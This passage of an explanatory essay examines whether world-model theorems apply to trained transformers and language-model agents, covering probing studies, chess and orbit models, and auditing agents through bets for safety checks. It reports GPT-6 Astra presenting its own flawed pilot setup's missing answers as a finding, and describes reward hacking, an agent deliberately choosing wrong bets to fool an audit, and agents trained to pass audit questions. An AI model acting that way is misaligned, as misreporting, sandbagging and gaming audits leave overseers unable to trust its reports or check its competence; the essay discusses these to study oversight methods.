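The training objective can also change a model's internals without much effect on its performance. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next step. They prove that if both predictions are exact, the internal state must contain everything about the past needed to predict the future. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look up earlier steps at any point.

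Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in two random-walk models of the same size. They could read the street connections correctly in 94.8 per cent of cases with this method and 81.9 per cent with ordinary training. Yet the two models succeeded on 78.5 and 77.5 per cent of rides with forced detours.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The squared error of its predictions was less than a ten-thousandth of the variance in the positions (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. When they fitted a formula to its force predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, they got a different incorrect law of gravity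 each time.

However, a model can predict these orbits without computing forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse around its sun. A model can fit the ellipse to earlier positions and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse and computing forces can both give exact predictions, so even a model with optimal performance could be using either method.

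Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, produced both kinds of model by changing how many past positions a transformer could see. With two positions, they could read the force from its activations with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse's shape with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse's shape. The model with the longer history also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise, so choosing the better predictor would have meant choosing the less Newtonian model.

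The fine-tuning in the 2025 study may also have damaged the internal representation it was meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment, but used a linear probe to estimate the force from the network before fine-tuning it. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning, the network's force predictions had a correlation of 0.05. All the fine-tuning examples had the same star mass, and the network lost information about the planets' speed and distance during fine-tuning.

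A linear probe on the raw positions reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network had done much of the force calculation itself. But estimates from the probe on the network were still off by 24.5 per cent on average, and the network may not use the force even if a probe can read it. Liu and colleagues could also partly read the force from their ellipse-fitting model. The probe results also don't fully resolve Vafa and colleagues' question of how a model generalizes from a few examples of a new task.

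Internò and colleagues also derive a bound in the form of an approximation-tolerant theorem. It covers networks that use their activations to predict how a system's state will change. The best linear probe for a physical quantity such as force has an error of at most a constant times the prediction error, plus terms for the size of the time step and for how far the quantity is from being a linear function of the state. These extra terms remain even when prediction is perfect, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the probe will be accurate. The world-model theorems don't apply here because these networks don't choose actions.

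### Chess models that almost never break the rules

In chess, the gap on the ordinary test can be even smaller. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on records of chess games. The models with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time in games they hadn't seen.

Balogh and Jelasity then played against each model, choosing the legal move that made an illegal reply most likely. This forced every model into an illegal move in at least some games. A model trained on 10 million random games made one in 97 per cent of games. A model trained on 16 million human games did better, but still made one in just under 40 per cent of games that began like its training data, and in 86 per cent of games that began with 60 random moves. The exact result about legal next steps requires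 a model to be right after every legal sequence, so it doesn't apply to any of these models.

A probe could often read the board from the activations even when a model made an illegal move. In one set of attacks on the model trained on 10 million random games, 86 per cent of the illegal moves were illegal on the board that the probe read. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board information has little causal role in choosing moves. But they probed only the last layer, and a network may use the board only in earlier layers. In the taxi model, for example, the position was easiest to read at layer 18 of 48.

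### Do equally good models become alike?

Networks with nearly equal scores can retain differences from their earlier training. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories but then received the same further training. Their accuracies, both about 98.5 per cent, differed by 0.25 percentage points on average. They still disagreed on 2.7 per cent of predictions, and a measure of the differences between their internal representations remained clearly above zero.

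Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a trend in the other direction in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They varied the image-processing part of a world model and found that more capable models had internal structures that were geometrically more alike. They could also transfer features from one model to another with only a limited loss of performance. The two studies are compatible, because representations can become more similar without becoming the same. But all the models that Li and colleagues compared shared one basic design, which may explain some of the similarity.

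### Were these models near-optimal at all?

A defender of the necessity theorems can reply that the taxi and chess models were near-optimal only on easy tests. If a richer test includes the unfamiliar situations w times as often, the same gaps in what a model has learned can cause up to w times as large a loss of performance. For the positions where the random-walk taxi model failed most, w was 54. In the detour test, the model with the good map also did far better than the two with poor ones, as the theorems would lead us to expect.

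The reply is right, but it means that a high score on ordinary work is weak evidence of internal structure. Anyone who makes this reply also has to specify the richer test in advance. Otherwise, whenever a high-scoring system turns out to lack the structure, they can add its failures to the test and declare that it was never near-optimal. A system that fails the richer test may still have the structure, as the random-walk model did, but the theorems don't cover such systems.

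A system that passes every case in a richer test may still fail in some situations. If it passes N randomly chosen tests, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability of failing another such test is at most about 3/N, or 0.03 per cent for 10,000 tests. A deliberate search can find failures that random sampling would probably miss, as the attacks on the chess models did.

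## What could these theorems establish about today's most capable AI models?

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly reads the latest observation and picks an action, such as clicking a button, until the task is finished. Before applying a world-model theorem to such an agent, an evaluator has to show that the agent meets the theorem's premises. Nobody can currently show this for ordinary work on the open internet. An evaluator can show it in a purpose-built test environment, but already knows how that environment works, so the theorem can only show what the agent has learned about it.

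### States and goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a finite set of states that the agent can see and return to. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the latest observation as the state and also shows the agent a limited number of earlier turns. But a web agent's observation might be a page that doesn't show whether another customer has just taken the last seat on a flight. If the state instead included everything that had happened so far, no state would occur twice, yet the bets in the proof require the agent to return to the same state dozens of times. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone, so the agent can't return to the state it was in before.

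An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by using a sandbox, an isolated copy of a website with a fixed list of pages, fixed probabilities and a way back from every page. The result then applies to the sandbox, and to the real site only as far as the two behave alike.

The premise about goals is easier to meet. The taxi models accepted only an origin and a destination, but a language model accepts any goal that an evaluator can put into words. For example, the evaluator could ask it to either scroll up and then have at most five of its next ten clicks on a button succeed, or scroll down and then have more than five succeed. The agent's first scroll is its bet on how many clicks will succeed, so it can't test the button before betting.

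Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. The original theorem doesn't allow for this, but the later results by Cifuentes and Nayebi do. The evaluator can estimate the agent's probability of making each bet by repeating the request many times. Rewording a goal may also change the answer, in which case the results hold only for the wording tested.

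### Why a success rate isn't a failure rate

The theorem compares an agent's score with the best achievable score, which benchmarks rarely report. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If a perfect agent would score 100 per cent, Astra loses about 27 per cent of the best achievable score. If some tasks are impossible and a perfect agent would score 75 per cent, Astra loses only about 3 per cent. The 72.6 per cent is also an average, so an agent with this score might fail completely at some achievable tasks, which would make its worst-case failure rate δ equal to 1.

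If an agent achieves a goal with success rate V, its δ for that goal is at most 1 − V, because no agent can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models win over 90 per cent of runs of the strategy video game Slay the Spire at base difficulty, so for that goal δ is below 0.1. But the bets that reveal most about a probability have nearly even odds. Even a perfect agent wins only about half of these, so its success rate can't show that δ is much below 0.5.

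Tests of paid work use a different standard. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. An agent could match the professional on every project and still fall far short of the best possible work.

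The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it, so the 65 per cent should not be read as a chance of success.

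In a small enough environment, an evaluator can estimate the best achievable score. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), a language model turned a written description into an environment with explicit rules. A conventional learning algorithm then trained in that environment to find an optimal policy, and language-model agents acted in it turn by turn. If the algorithm falls short of the optimum, the evaluator will underestimate the language models' failure rates. Suppose the true optimum is 80 per cent, the algorithm reaches 76 and a language model reaches 72. The language model's failure rate then appears to be about 0.05 but is really 0.1. If the evaluator knows all the transition probabilities and there are few enough states, they can avoid this error by calculating the optimum exactly.

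### Strong in some places, weak in others

The worst-case theorem also requires a single failure rate for every goal, and the strongest models of late 2026 perform unevenly across tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Among earlier models, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 on the one for software engineering, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

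A model's performance can also vary widely within a single task. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes a model that often works at expert level but falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick writes that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder to list in advance, which an evaluator would have to do to exclude them from a test.

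Hong and colleagues describe a failure in which GPT-6 Astra, while running a pilot experiment on other models, limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Astra may have lacked information about what such a tight limit would do, or it may have had the information and not used it. The failure alone doesn't show which, but a bet about the limit's effect could help to distinguish the two explanations.

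### A worked audit

Suppose a sandbox contains a booking site whose "confirm" button works half the time. An evaluator wants to show that this probability can be inferred from the agent's choices to within 0.05. If the agent has a failure rate of at most 0.1 for every goal, the worst-case bound requires a goal depth of 224, which means bets on about 112 clicks. Much of this depth is needed only because the proof uses a loose inequality. With exact binomial probabilities, 12 clicks would be enough, because an agent that switches its bet at six successes in 12 can stay within that failure rate only if the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55.

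The transition-by-transition bound of Lu and colleagues needs a depth of 10 if the failure rate is at most 0.01. Their formula counts tries, so this means ten clicks, which Richens and colleagues would count as a depth of 21. The evaluator asks the agent to choose between zero successes and one, one and two, and so on up to nine and ten. An optimal agent's answers place the probability between 5/11 and 6/11, so the estimate is 0.5. For a failure rate of 0.01, the error is at most 0.049.

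The table gives the number of clicks that each published bound needs for an error of at most 0.05.

| Failure rate | Worst-case bound | Transition-by-transition bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 112 | 33 |
| 0.15 | 118 | No number is enough |

The newer bound needs far fewer clicks when the agent is nearly perfect on the questions, but no number of clicks is enough once the failure rate exceeds about 0.14.

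Counting wins isn't a practical way to check a failure rate of 0.01. In the choice between four and five successes, the better option wins 24.6 per cent of the time and the other 20.5 per cent. Confirming that an agent's success rate is within 1 per cent of the best would take more than 80,000 runs, or over 800,000 clicks. The evaluator could use those clicks to estimate the button's probability directly to within about 0.001. Lu and colleagues avoid this problem only because their procedure starts from the true probability or a close estimate of it.

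The worst-case audit has a similar problem. A single run of a bet on 112 clicks gives the evaluator 112 observations of the button, and counting the successes typically estimates the button's success probability to within 0.047. So an evaluator who can run the bets can learn about the button without the agent. The reason to run the audit is to find out whether the agent has this information.

Auditing every transition on a large site would take too many questions. Lu and colleagues suggest focusing on the bottlenecks that determine whether a long task succeeds, such as logging in, selecting the right version of a product or submitting a checkout form. Their certification covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, and they leave agents that choose at random to future work.

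### Attempts with language models

No published study appears to have recovered a world model from the bets of a current language-model agent. Researchers more often ask the model for predictions. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) lists work that does this for reasoning, web navigation, text-based simulation and training other agents. The paper's own system uses a language model to predict how well proposed experiments will turn out, runs a few of the most promising ones, and gives the model their results.

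Asking a model for a prediction takes much less work than asking it for dozens of bets, but its answer may not reflect the information it has, as Damani and colleagues found for stated confidence. Letcher and colleagues' method needs the agent's estimate of each action's value, which a language-model agent doesn't normally produce.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining the theory with language models. An affordance here is a state-action pair in which the action is likely to have its intended result. For instance, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room. A partial world model predicts results only for these pairs, so the agent doesn't need to know what happens when it tries something that is unlikely to work.

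Their theorem also weakens the premise about competence. The agent's success probability may fall more than ζ below the best achievable, but only with a probability of at most q for each task. The error in a recovered transition probability then exceeds φ + ε with a probability of at most

ρ^(nε)/(1 − ρ), where φ = ½·√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(q(1 − q)).

At a depth of 100, with ζ = 0.1 and q = 0.05, φ is 0.055, and the probability of an error above 0.105 is at most 2.8 per cent.

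This would suit uneven agents if their failures on different tasks were independent, as the theorem assumes. But an agent with a wrong belief fails on many related tasks at once. If it acts as though a button works 60 per cent of the time when the true figure is 50 per cent, then in bets on 100 clicks it loses more than 0.1 at every threshold from 51 to 59. If those nine failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.05, they would happen together about twice in a trillion cases, so the assumption nearly rules out the kind of error that an audit should look for.

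The experiments don't test the theorem, because nobody recovered a world model from the language model's choices. Khetarpal and colleagues asked a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and compared planning over all actions with planning over only those the model listed as possible. With three blocks, the restricted planner found a solution in an average of 2.75 simulations, while the unrestricted one found none in four. With seven blocks, the average reward was 0.21 with the restriction and −0.84 without it. These averages come from only four runs each, but they suggest that a language model's predictions are more useful for planning when it first rules out impossible actions.

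### What a passed audit would show

If the agent passed the booking-site audit, the evaluator would know that the agent's choices contain accurate predictive information about the "confirm" button. The information might come from the network's training or from instructions in the prompt. To tell which, the evaluator could repeat the audit without those instructions.

The result wouldn't show what the agent is trying to achieve. Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly identical models from agents with very different objectives, so two agents could pass the same audit while pursuing different goals. The result also wouldn't show how the agent uses the information.

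Some questions about cause and effect would also stay open. Nayebi proves that knowing the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes doesn't generally determine what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill without it and keep ill every patient who would have recovered. Both possibilities give the same transition probabilities, so an agent can win every bet without knowing which is true.

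Passing at one button guarantees nothing about the next. Lu and colleagues also make no claim about transitions that fail certification, since an agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it.

### Extracting world models for safety checks

Richens and colleagues propose extracting world models from capable agents to make AI safer. Several safety approaches need an accurate model of the effects of an agent's actions, for example to reject a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out. People may not be able to build such a model themselves. AI systems already solve some prediction problems in domains that people can't yet model, and it is hard to supervise an agent that knows more about its environment than its supervisor does.

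The theorem suggests that such an agent's own choices could supply the missing model. The model's guaranteed accuracy would improve as agents became better at long tasks. Richens and colleagues expect reward hacking to matter most in those same tasks. In reward hacking, an agent earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Extracting the model from the agent's choices doesn't require access to the network's weights, so an outside evaluator could use the procedure on a company's private AI model.

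However, the guarantee depends on the agent's failure rate, which nobody can calculate without knowing the best achievable score, and people usually don't know that score in a domain they can't model. An agent may outperform every human expert and still be far from optimal. The evaluator would have to assume that the agent was competent, and a wrong assumption could produce a false model in which a bad agent looks good. An agent could also produce such a model by deliberately choosing the wrong bets. It would fail the audit in a sandbox with known probabilities, but the evaluator might not notice elsewhere.

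The evaluator also has to list the states. This is easy for a booking site, but it may be hard when an agent understands a chemical process better than its supervisors do, because the agent may rely on distinctions they have no names for. A model that uses only the states the supervisors can list could leave out the danger.

Small errors matter too when a plan has many steps. If each of ten steps seems to work 95 per cent of the time, give or take 5 points, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent. The theorem also allows an imperfect agent to miss rare events, which include many accidents.

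A supporter can answer that an extracted model can be useful without a guarantee. Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals. An evaluator could test an extracted model's predictions on new cases and investigate wherever they differed from the agent's stated predictions. But confidence in the model would then come from those tests, and supervisors most need a model for actions that are too dangerous to test.

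Lu and colleagues propose a more modest "scoped audit". Evaluators would certify individual transitions in a trusted test environment, and developers would let the agent rely on those transitions as steps in longer plans. The audit applies the theorem where its premises can be checked, and would show developers which parts of an environment the agent models accurately enough to work in. It provides no guarantee in environments that nobody has modelled.

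They also suggest training agents harder on bottlenecks that matter for long tasks, to enlarge the certified region. But an agent trained on the audit's own questions might learn to win the bets without using the information in its ordinary work. The audit would still correctly show that the agent's choices contained the information, but passing it would no longer be much evidence that the agent would complete a booking.
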